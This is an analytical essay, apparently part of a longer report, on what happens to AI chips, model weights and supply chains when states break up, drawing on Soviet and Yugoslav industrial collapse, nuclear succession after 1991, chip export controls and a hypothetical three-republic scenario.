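Manus moved to gain access to foreign capital and customers, not to avoid safety rules. Small writes that founders and investors had hoped "Singapore-washing" would let them escape interference from both Beijing and Washington, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Other moves across borders are equally commercial. Chinese companies rent data centers in Southeast Asia to get chips they cannot buy, and American companies build in the Gulf for its electricity and money.

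There is no well-known example of a leading developer moving its headquarters to another country to escape a safety rule. The closest case so far is a threat by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

### Few binding rules to escape

The lack of examples might mean that safety rules don't drive developers away, or that few countries have rules strict enough to test this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence for the second explanation. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has no developer of leading models but has some influence over how people use them. The twenty are the EU, its members France and Germany, and seventeen others, including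 Japan, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya.

Five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and proposals published by July 30, 2026. They looked for four kinds of provision on general-purpose AI: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no such provision only after completing a search and asking an outside expert to check the results. The survey leaves out defense and national security, where many rules are secret, and it is still a working paper. AI models helped extract much of the data.

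Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are legally binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to concern how a system is used as what it can do, so a developer could usually train a dangerous model lawfully as long as nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.

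A developer that wanted to avoid a duty to test its models could therefore choose among seventeen of these jurisdictions. Most could not offer enough compute for a leading model. The United Arab Emirates is a possible exception because of the cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, but the cluster would depend on American export licenses.

A developer that moved but kept its European customers might be able to limit its compliance with EU rules to the European market. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. When the EU tightened its privacy law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and after paying for that they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full risk assessment only for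 Europe, and that paperwork costs little compared with the model.

Iradukunda (2025) disagrees about the most capable models, arguing that companies that sign the EU's code of practice would tend to apply its safety measures worldwide. The measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Both arguments can hold, but for different duties. A developer that removes a dangerous ability during training removes it for every customer, but a developer that reports to a European regulator need not send the report to anyone else. Where a rule mainly requires documents, companies can avoid most of it outside Europe without moving, so a count of relocations would not include them.

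## Production chains cut by new borders

When a state breaks up, a factory can end up in a different country from its suppliers. If one successor state has the design office, another the engine plant and a third the assembly hall, none of them can make the finished product alone, and any of them can stop production by refusing to supply the others. Production can also stop even when all three would gain from continuing.

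### How bargaining can stop production

A Soviet factory often had only one known supplier for a part and one known buyer for its output. Planners in Moscow could order the supplier to deliver, so the factory did not have to bargain. Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, study what happens when no one can give such orders.

Suppose a raw material passes through three producers before a final firm sells the product for $1. Half-finished goods are worthless to anyone outside the chain, no court enforces contracts signed in advance, and each buyer and seller split the gain equally. The third producer then gets 50 cents, the second gets 25 and the first gets 12.5. The supplier of the raw material will sell to the first producer only if its best alternative, c, is worth less than 12.5 cents. With n producers, production goes ahead only if c is below (1/2)^n dollars. With ten producers,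 a supplier with an alternative worth a tenth of a cent won't sell, and the $1 product isn't made. Blanchard and Kremer suggest picturing a good that has to travel through n Soviet republics.

The other main example is a factory that needs n inputs, each from a different supplier. If it gets them all, it makes goods worth $1 per input, and if any is missing it makes nothing. Each supplier has another use for its input, equally likely to be worth any amount between zero and m dollars. Only the supplier knows this value and could overstate it, so the factory offers every supplier the same price, p.

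If p is no more than m, each supplier accepts with probability p/m, and all n accept with probability (p/m)^n. A higher price makes this more likely but leaves less profit. The factory's best offer is n/(n + 1), or m if m is lower. The probability that production goes ahead is therefore [n/((n + 1)m)]^n, or 1 if the fraction in brackets exceeds 1.

If m is $1.20, a factory with two inputs offers each supplier 67 cents. Each accepts 56% of the time, and both accept 31% of the time. A factory with ten inputs offers each supplier 91 cents, which each accepts 76% of the time, but all ten accept only 6% of the time. The suppliers' alternatives are worth 60 cents on average, so the ten would almost always earn more in total by supplying the factory.

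| Highest possible value of a supplier's alternative | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| $1.00 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| $1.20 | 31% | 20% | 6% |
| $1.50 | 20% | 8% | 0.7% |

The top row shows that having many suppliers is not enough to cause a collapse. If the suppliers' alternatives are poor, the factory can pay them all enough to deliver. Production is at risk when suppliers have better options, such as selling their metal abroad, and nobody can punish them for failing to deliver. In the model, if the best alternatives are worth only slightly more than $1, a small fine is enough to keep the factory running. After 1991, Moscow could still fine a supplier in Omsk but not one in Kharkiv, which was in newly independent Ukraine.

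Essential staff can cause a similar collapse if they must decide whether to stay before knowing what their colleagues will do. Suppose a team with any replacements produces a fifth as much as the original team, and outside jobs pay at most 1% more than the original team's wage. Expected output is 92% of normal if the firm has two essential people, but 21% if it has three. Each person stays only if the others probably will, and a third person adds enough doubt that nearly everyone takes an outside job.

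### What happened to Soviet output

In ten of the fifteen former Soviet countries, official GDP in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Part of the recorded fall was activity that had moved off the books, but an estimate that includes this activity still puts the region's decline from 1989 to 1994 at 35%.

If bargaining failures were to blame, output should have fallen most for products with many inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, mostly from 1992 to 1994. Their complexity index is 1 minus the sum of the squared input shares, so a good with one input scores 0 and a good with ten equal inputs scores 0.9. Medical equipment scored 0.94 and cotton products 0.19. Output fell by 46% on average, and by 3 to 8 percentage points more for goods one standard deviation higher in complexity.

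Complexity therefore seems to have mattered, but it accounts for only a small part of the decline. Durable goods are often complex, and their sales fall further in any recession. Allowing for durability alone reduces the estimated effect of complexity by about 40%. However, the complexity index is crude, ranking logging as more complex than railway equipment, and random errors like this would make the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

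In surveys, firms in Russia and Kyrgyzstan reported shortages far more often than firms in Poland. In 1992, 46% of Russian industrial firms said that shortages of materials limited their production, and about a fifth still did over the next three years. In Poland the figure never exceeded 6% from late 1993 on. In Kyrgyzstan in 1993, 26% to 63% of firms, depending on the industry, named shortages as their main problem.

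The Kyrgyz survey also contains the best evidence against blaming the borders for the shortages. Industries that got more of their materials from abroad did not report more shortages. Blanchard and Kremer conclude that the shortages came mainly from disorganization inside the country, which would have followed the end of central planning even without a breakup.

Later studies found the effect in some places but not others. Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms and found that disorganization held back employment and productivity in those dating from the Soviet period. When they added 150 Russian firms, they found that disorganization limited employment in Ukraine but not in Russia.

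Firms also found ways around the problem. Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, reproduced Blanchard and Kremer's result with 165 Ukrainian barter deals from 1997, but argue that barter helped because goods could serve as collateral when nobody could enforce a debt. *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?* acknowledges the disruption but documents business associations that formed to coordinate trade. A production chain may therefore stay broken only until firms learn to trust their old partners or find new ones.

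### Missiles from Dnipro

Soviet missiles used far more specialized parts than the goods in these studies. One of the largest Soviet missile plants, Yuzhmash, was in the Ukrainian city of Dnipropetrovsk, now Dnipro, next to the design bureau Yuzhnoye. Yuzhnoye designed the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missile, and Yuzhmash built it. Both depended on Russia for nuclear warheads, many components and, above all, orders, since the Soviet military was their only customer.

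After 1991, Russia had SS-18s in its silos, but Yuzhmash, the plant that built them, was in Ukraine, which had agreed to give up nuclear weapons and made no more intercontinental missiles. The two countries kept part of the chain working. Ukrainian specialists helped maintain Russia's SS-18s until 2014. Yuzhmash also built the Zenit, a space rocket with Russian engines that a Boeing-led venture launched from a converted Norwegian oil platform. It later made the first stage of the American Antares rocket, which also used Russian engines. A rocket could cross three borders before launch as long as a customer paid and the governments allowed it.

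This ended when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine banned military cooperation with it. Russian orders dried up, and by early 2015 Yuzhmash was sending workers home without pay. The last Antares with a Ukrainian first stage flew in August 2023. In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Yuzhmash site.

The time Russia took to replace what it had lost varied widely. The Topol-M, a smaller solid-fuel missile, began as a joint project with Yuzhnoye, but a Moscow institute finished it alone and the first ones entered service in 1997. Sarmat, the Russian replacement for the SS-18, did not make its first full test flight until April 2022. The border was only one cause of that delay. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and it had signed a treaty that would have banned heavy missiles, though the treaty never took effect. Its old SS-18s also remained in service,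 so a replacement was less urgent.

### Did an idle plant supply North Korea?

A plant without orders may become dangerous in another way if its staff sell their knowledge or leftover stock. In 2017, North Korea tested two long-range missiles, the Hwasong-12 and the Hwasong-14, much sooner than most experts had expected. Elleman argued in *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success* that North Korea had acquired a high-performance engine from abroad. He calculated the engine's thrust from photographs and videos of the launches and identified the engine as a modified RD-250, a Soviet model that Yuzhmash had built.

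Space War's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* quotes Elleman's suggestion that hard-pressed workers in Dnipro and nearby Pavlohrad were vulnerable to arms dealers and criminals. The engines are less than two meters tall, so smugglers could have sent them through Russia by train. He did not accuse the Ukrainian government, and Yuzhmash denied any involvement.

American intelligence also identified the engine as a variant of the RD-250, with the same 48 tons of thrust, but thought it had probably not been made in Russia or Ukraine, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017). Pollack wrote in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman's analysis and a New York Times article based on it contained crucial mistakes. CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* reports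 that several other missile experts were skeptical.

The original RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine has one. In *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm*, RussianSpaceWeb doubts that North Korea could easily have copied and redesigned such a complex engine. This makes a quick conversion of smuggled engines less likely and suggests that North Korea either had years to work on the design or had help from people who knew it.

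Even if the design did leak, it might not have come from Dnipro. The bureau that created the RD-250 is now the Russian company Energomash, and Yuzhmash had shipped rockets with these engines to Russia. NCNK's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* lists two other Soviet engines that North Korea had already reverse engineered. One, the 4D10, powered a submarine-launched missile designed in the Russian city of Miass. In 1992, Russian officials at a Moscow airport stopped dozens of missile specialists from Miass and their relatives who were on their way to North Korea.

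North Korea certainly tried to get secrets from Dnipro. In 2012, a Ukrainian court convicted two North Koreans of trying to obtain missile documents from a Yuzhnoye employee, who had reported them. The case shows that a struggling plant attracts buyers. The engine's Soviet ancestry is well established, but the place, date and seller are not, so the dispute over the engines gives only weak support to the claim that idle plants leak.

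### Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia

Yugoslavia is a clearer example of a leak. In October 2002, NATO-led peacekeepers searched Orao, an aircraft plant in the Serb part of Bosnia, and found evidence that it was servicing jet engines for Iraq in breach of a UN embargo. Yugoimport, a state-owned arms trader in Belgrade, had arranged the work. The plant and the trader were by then in different countries, but the illegal business with Iraq had given them a reason to work together again.

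Yugoslavia had deliberately spread its arms industry across its republics, with many factories in the Bosnian mountains, where an invader would have trouble reaching them. For example, a plant in Slavonski Brod, Croatia, assembled the M-84 tank using a gun made in Novi Travnik and an engine made in the Sarajevo area, both in Bosnia, and electronics from several republics. Regular production stopped when the federation fell apart in 1991 and 1992. Croatia later assembled a small number of tanks, but no successor state resumed production on the old scale.

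Rifles, mortars and ammunition need fewer specialized parts than tanks, and factories in several republics kept making them throughout the fighting. This fits Blanchard and Kremer's prediction, although war and the UN arms embargo would have disrupted tank production even if every factory had been in one republic. Losing the tank industry also did little to limit the violence. About 100,000 people died in the Bosnian war, mostly from weapons the armies already had or could still make.

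Czechoslovakia split peacefully on January 1, 1993. Most of its tank production was in Slovakia, while the Czech lands made aircraft, radar and trucks. The two new states formed a customs union the same day, and trade between them fell but did not stop. Slovakia later developed the Zuzana howitzer, which is mounted on a truck chassis from the Czech company Tatra. Blanchard and Kremer's figures for the Czech Republic begin in the quarter of the split. They show that between 3 and 9% of manufacturers reported shortages of materials, about the same as in Western Europe.

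Arms production in both halves of Czechoslovakia had already shrunk sharply before the split, because Warsaw Pact orders had ended and the government in Prague had decided to cut exports. The split therefore did not test how a busy arms industry would cope with a new border, but it shows that a production chain can survive one if goods can cross freely and courts on both sides enforce contracts.

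### Four vetoes over AI chips

AI chip production has been international from the start, and no country could make a leading AI chip by itself today. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. ASML's machines include German mirrors and a light source developed in San Diego.

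This chain works for the reasons Blanchard and Kremer give for the success of complex production in the West. Companies can enforce contracts, pay on delivery and expect to deal with each other for years. Those protections weaken if a company expects the relationship to end. A government that announces a plan to replace a foreign supplier, or threatens to cut off a foreign customer, can therefore damage cooperation long before it acts.

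Each of the four governments can block supplies to a buyer by forbidding its own companies to take part, but some bans would affect the buyer sooner than others. If Taiwan stopped TSMC from making a company's chips, deliveries would end within months. If Korea blocked memory sales, chipmakers could continue until their stocks ran out. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling new machines, factories could still use the ones they had, as long as someone could repair them.

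A buyer can escape a veto only by replacing that stage or finding another supplier, and China is trying to replace all four stages. Its weakest point is lithography. ASML has never been allowed to sell its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to Chinese customers, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of these chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

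China also prepared for tighter controls by stockpiling equipment, which a veto on new sales does not affect. Its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, its factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023.

### Nexperia

A dispute over much simpler chips shows how quickly the two halves of a broken production chain can try to replace each other. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute*). According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, Nexperia's European plants made wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and a plant in Dongguan,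 China, cut, packaged and tested the chips for about 70% of its shipments.

In autumn 2025, the Dutch government intervened to prevent Nexperia from moving operations to China, and Nexperia's Chinese chief executive lost his post. Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* reports that China suspended exports of the company's finished chips on October 4, which soon caused shortages at carmakers. The Chinese subsidiary declared its independence, and the European headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying the subsidiary had not paid. The two governments soon eased their measures, but Dutch court orders remained in force and the company stayed divided.

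Companies normally avoid the bargaining problem by owning several stages of production, because headquarters can give orders to every plant. At Nexperia, this stopped working once managers in Dongguan could ignore headquarters in Nijmegen with the Chinese government's support, which effectively split the company between the two countries.

Each side then began building what it lacked. The Dutch side planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and aimed to get 90% of its production from outside China by mid-2026. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that the Chinese side had announced by March 2026 that it was making its own chips from larger, 12-inch wafers. By September, it claimed to have rebuilt its supply chain. It has a strong interest in appearing independent, but the Dutch side has partly confirmed the claim. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival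 chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages on the grounds that the Chinese operation has become a competitor. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

Before the dispute, either government could stop most of Nexperia's output. If both rebuilding efforts succeed, there will be two supply chains, and neither government will be able to stop the other's. The first announcement of independent production came about five months after China's export ban. A similar break in AI chip production would last much longer, because AI chips need the most advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory, and basic car chips do not.

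### The MATCH Act

The United States wants to use the Dutch and Japanese vetoes as well as its own. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, is meant to make the allies' rules match American ones.

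Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the spring version of the bill would ban sales of the better DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also require licenses, which officials would normally refuse, for equipment, spare parts and repairs at five named Chinese companies. American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories, then 150 days to persuade the allies to adopt the same controls. If they failed, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which it already uses for chips made in Taiwan.

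By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense package, but Congress had not passed it. Eastland reports that negotiators had softened the servicing terms, so that companies would need American permission to repair restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

The Dutch government called the US bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It has restricted ASML's exports itself since 2019, so the dispute is largely about who decides. The Netherlands can currently refuse restrictions it thinks go too far, but the bill would let the United States overrule it. That would move the production chain from several independent vetoes toward a single controller.

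Supporters of a ban on DUV machines say that China will keep making AI chips unless it loses access to them. Hindustan Times argues that a ban would speed up the search for substitutes and deprive Western toolmakers of sales that pay for research. Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Controls tightened over the same years, but China was also subsidizing its toolmakers heavily, so the figures do not show how much of the growth the controls caused. Chinese toolmakers have progressed much more slowly in lithography. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that chipmakers were using the leading Chinese scanner in production.

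Refusing to service lithography machines may be the most effective control, because the machines need regular maintenance and a refusal would affect those China already has. But a lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times warns that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese rival could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. As in Dnipro, cutting off a plant's normal business might spread the skills that the controls were meant to protect.

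### Chips that are already installed

These vetoes affect only future capacity, since none of them switches off a finished chip. The effect of a break in production depends on whether it hits one buyer or all buyers.

If only one country loses its chip supply, it falls behind quickly, since the world's stock of compute may be growing 2.5-fold a year. If a war or an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories for a year, the world would end that year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but every country would keep roughly its present share.

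Existing uses would continue in both cases. Suppose a new state inherits two thousand H100s and can never buy another chip. At 24 chips per copy, it could run 83 copies of Kimi K3 at first. If 5% of the chips failed each year, it could still run 64 copies after five years.

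## Weapons inherited by successor states, and AI assets in a breakup

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 29,000 nuclear weapons were spread across four new states. Five years later, only Russia still had any. No other breakup has scattered so many weapons of mass destruction. How Russia got them back is the best available guide to what might happen to chips and model weights if the state holding them broke up.

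### Custody without use control

Russia inherited more than two thirds of the weapons. For the other three states, Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives these figures:

| | Intercontinental missiles | Warheads on them | Cruise missiles for bombers | Tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 | 1,240 | About 600 | About 2,600 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 1,040 | 370 | – |
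| Belarus | 81 | 81 | – | More than 100 |

Tactical weapons have a shorter range or a smaller yield than the strategic weapons in the other columns. Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest, but neither country could launch its weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the military commander of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of most former Soviet republics, held the authority to launch. The chains of command and the underground cables all led to Moscow.

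The official history of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quoted by the Cato Institute, places the preplanned launch codes in the rocket army's underground command centers in Ukraine, and only the authority to launch in Moscow. Part of what a launch required was therefore already in Ukrainian territory, though not under Ukrainian command. People often say, less precisely, that the codes were in Moscow too.

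Even custody was in dispute. In February 1992, crews loyal to Moscow flew six bombers from a Ukrainian air base to Russia and never brought them back. By mid-1993, the guards at Ukraine's central warhead stores had sworn an oath to Ukraine, but the top commanders of the missile forces kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

Several politicians wanted the new states to hold the weapons jointly. Nursultan Nazarbaev, the president of Kazakhstan, proposed dual control over them in November 1991. The US secretary of state, James Baker, insisted on a single authority but said that it could rest on collective decisions. Ukraine wanted a "blocking button" so that it could prevent a launch from its territory, but it never got one. In April 1992, the head of the Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems told Ukraine's Defense Council that nobody could add such a button without Russia's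 agreement.

### The tactical weapons go first

The tactical nuclear weapons were the most urgent problem, because they were numerous and many were small enough to steal. In the late 1980s, the Soviet military had begun secretly moving them to Russia from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons, and Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. These promises gave Moscow a public justification for its withdrawals if the republics objected.

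In December, the four states agreed that all the remaining tactical weapons would go to Russia by July 1, 1992. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the shipments in late February because he had no assurance that Russia was destroying the warheads. In April, he and Yeltsin agreed on a way to check this, the shipments resumed, and Ukraine met the deadline.

Ukraine had thus given up about 2,600 weapons before it had worked out what it wanted in return. Its claim to own the weapons on its soil became the center of its negotiating position only in early 1993. By then it had to ask for payment for uranium that was already in Russia, and Yeltsin at first refused to discuss compensation for the tactical warheads.

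### From Lisbon to Budapest

The strategic weapons fell under START, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 to cut such forces by up to 40%. Russia wanted to take over the Soviet side of the treaty alone, but many of the missiles were in other countries, which could refuse to let American inspectors in. If those countries joined START as Soviet successors, however, they might claim to be nuclear powers in their own right, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes only five.

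The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 dealt with both problems. It made all four successor states parties to START and obliged Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The United States also insisted that the leaders of those three states sign letters promising to remove every nuclear weapon within seven years. The protocol did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime.

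Belarus joined the NPT first, in February 1993, and set no conditions. An American negotiator compared persuading it to "kicking open an open door". But it was the last to be rid of its weapons. Its new president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, halted the withdrawal in July 1995 with 18 missiles left, because he expected Belarus and Russia to unite. The last missiles left in November 1996, after Moscow intervened.

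Nazarbaev argued that Kazakhstan was a "temporary" nuclear state. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had begun in 1949. Baker replied that the treaty had no temporary category. Nazarbaev gave up the claim during a visit to Washington in May 1992. He was also pursuing a deal there with the oil company Chevron, which wanted to invest $50 billion over 40 years.

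Ukraine held out longest, saying that it owned the weapons but did not seek to control them. Budjeryn's *Looking Back* describes this status as legal possession without operational control. She argues that the claim began as a demand for equality with Russia and later became a way to seek payment. In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament ratified START but rejected the obligation to join the NPT and agreed to give up only 42% of the warheads.

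Two months later, Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed an agreement that covered all of them. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to match the uranium in the warheads, including the tactical ones. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the United States provided $60 million to start the exchange, and Ukraine received relief from hundreds of millions of dollars of oil and gas debt. Clinton pointed to another $175 million in American aid for dismantling the weapons. The parties could calculate a fair amount of fuel because Ukrainian scientists with old Soviet security clearances knew how much material each type of warhead contained.

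Ukraine also wanted security guarantees, but the United States and Britain offered only "assurances". CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* explains that a guarantee would have implied a commitment to use military force. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, they and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion. After the signing, Ukraine's new president, Leonid Kuchma, said, "If tomorrow Russia goes into the Crimea no one will even raise an eyebrow." Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

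The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996 according to Budjeryn, or in June according to the National Security Archive (2019). Ukraine could not take them back if the other side broke the promises it had made in return.

### Why the three states gave them up

One explanation is that the successor states could not use the weapons. The speaker of Belarus's parliament, Stanislau Shushkevich, told its members that "we have nothing to do with these weapons", since Belarus did not control them. The Cato Institute similarly argues that Ukraine could not deter anyone with missiles it could not launch. This was true in 1992 but might not have remained so, because Ukraine had built 46 of the missiles itself and the Kharkiv firm knew how to design missile guidance systems. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* contends that archival records contradict the belief that Ukraine lacked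 the technical means to operate the weapons. VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), an account of a talk on Budjeryn's book of that name, reports her conclusion that Ukraine had a real but high-risk option of keeping them.

Cost made that option unattractive. Ukraine could not service the warheads, which were nearing the end of their working lives, and the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences estimated that the nuclear industry it would need would cost $3 billion. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) introduces Ukrainian documents from 1992 and 1993 which show that the country's leaders worried about the safety of warheads that only Russia could maintain. A retired general, Volodymyr Tolubko, argued that a nuclear force would be cheaper than modernizing a large conventional army, but his plan required close cooperation with Russia, which most Ukrainian leaders feared.

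The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess. The United States and its allies tied diplomatic recognition to a pledge to disarm, but Belarus was already willing, and Ukraine got better terms by resisting for more than two years. The pressure also backfired with some local politicians. When Western delegations arrived in capitals facing economic collapse and asked first about nuclear weapons, these politicians concluded that anything so important to Washington must be worth keeping.

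Belarus and Ukraine declared in July 1990, while they were still Soviet republics, that they intended to be free of nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned much of their public against anything nuclear. Ukrainian supporters of independence also believed that a nuclear force tied to Russia's would keep the whole country tied to Russia. After independence, Ukraine's foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would put the country in violation of the nonproliferation regime, at a time when Iraq and North Korea showed the consequences of doing so. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* quotes Budjeryn's judgment that the NPT was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge.

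None of the three states had use control, so its absence cannot explain why Belarus gave way at once and Ukraine did not. But it probably gave other considerations time to influence Ukraine's decision. Politicians in Kyiv argued for more than two years about money, status and the Russian threat, and during that time nobody there could launch a missile.

### Uranium, anthrax and cruise missiles

Negotiators had lists of the missiles and could count their silos, but the new states also inherited things that no treaty listed.

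The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, held highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet program to fuel submarine reactors. The United States learned of it only after Kazakhstan became independent. In Project Sapphire, a secret operation in 1994, an American team spent weeks packing the uranium and flew it to the United States with Kazakhstan's consent. Budjeryn gives the amount as 500 kilograms, and other accounts give nearly 600. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the store could have supplied around 20 bombs. Anyone who knew of the uranium could weigh it, and Kazakhstan no longer had it after the flight.

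In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a factory at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, to make anthrax for weapons, violating the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The factory could reportedly have produced about 300 tons of anthrax agent in several months of wartime production. Kazakhstan let American officials inspect it in 1995, and the United States later paid to demolish it.

Anthrax is a closer parallel to model weights than uranium is. The Americans could count the fermenters at Stepnogorsk and watch workers cut them up, but they could not confirm that nobody had kept a vial of the bacteria, from which a skilled person could grow any amount. The vial would have been of limited use without the plant and its staff, just as weights are of limited use without chips and engineers. Destroying the plant was therefore worthwhile even though someone might still have had a vial.

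In the third case, a known failure, arms dealers exported Kh-55 cruise missiles from Ukraine around 2000 and 2001 with papers that falsely named a Russian buyer. In 2005, Ukrainian prosecutors confirmed that twelve had gone to Iran and six to China. The Kh-55 was designed to carry a nuclear warhead more than 2,000 kilometers, but these missiles had none because Ukraine's warheads were already in Russia. Iran later unveiled a cruise missile that many analysts believe it derived from the Kh-55.

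Budjeryn notes that published estimates of how many such missiles Ukraine inherited range from 588 to more than 1,000. The eighteen missiles sold were only 3% of the lower figure, and the gap between the estimates is more than twenty times that number, so no outsider comparing published totals could have noticed that they were missing.

### What American money bought

The United States paid for much of the work of securing and dismantling Soviet weapons through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, also called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. Bush signed it into law on December 12, 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ended. Congress provided $400 million a year from the defense budget, which would come to $8 billion over two decades.

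By the program's own count, it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, most of them in Russia. Dividing the $8 billion by the number of warheads would be misleading, because the money also paid for chemical weapons destruction, secure storage and work at plants like Stepnogorsk, and START would have required many of the missile cuts anyway. Spending could be slow where relations were poor. By the end of 1996, the program had committed only $77 million of the $120 million available for Belarus.

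Under a separate program, Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted about 500 tons of weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sold the fuel to the United States for about $17 billion by 2013. At that price, the half ton from Ust-Kamenogorsk would have been worth $17 million. The diluted uranium still had a civilian use, and the buyer could measure what it received.

As far as anyone knows, no Soviet nuclear weapon reached a terrorist group or another government. This is only weak evidence that control was good, because weapons can be poorly controlled without any being lost. If the chance of such a loss was 2% under good control and 30% under poor control, and the two were equally likely to begin with, then learning that there was no loss raises the probability of good control only from 50% to 58%. Losses can also stay secret, and the Kh-55 sales took about four years to become public. If half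 of all losses would have stayed secret, the probability rises only to 54%.

Detailed records of warheads, shipments and storage sites are better evidence, because they show what the people in charge did. A state with AI assets would have such records for its chips, but it could not have a complete record of a model's copies.

### A constructed breakup

The following scenario is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative. A federation with one frontier developer divides peacefully into three republics, Capital, Coast and Highlands. The developer's best model has one trillion weights, which take up two terabytes. Each running copy needs about 30 H100s.

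| | Capital | Coast | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in its data center | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| The developer's engineers | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| Other assets | Headquarters | Port where new chips arrive | Warehouse of spare parts |

In the first version of the scenario, every data center has a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights. In the second, every copy is encrypted, and the chips will decrypt it only if two of the three republics renew their approval each day.

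### With a full copy at every site

On the first day, each republic can run the model without asking the others. Headquarters may still be able to log in to the two distant data centers and delete the weights there, but only until local staff change the passwords or unplug the network. The withdrawal of the tactical weapons suggests that headquarters should delete the weights immediately, or preferably before the breakup, before anyone claims them. But whereas a truck that left a Ukrainian depot took the weapon with it, an engineer at Coast can copy two terabytes to another machine in under half an hour, and headquarters would then delete only the original.

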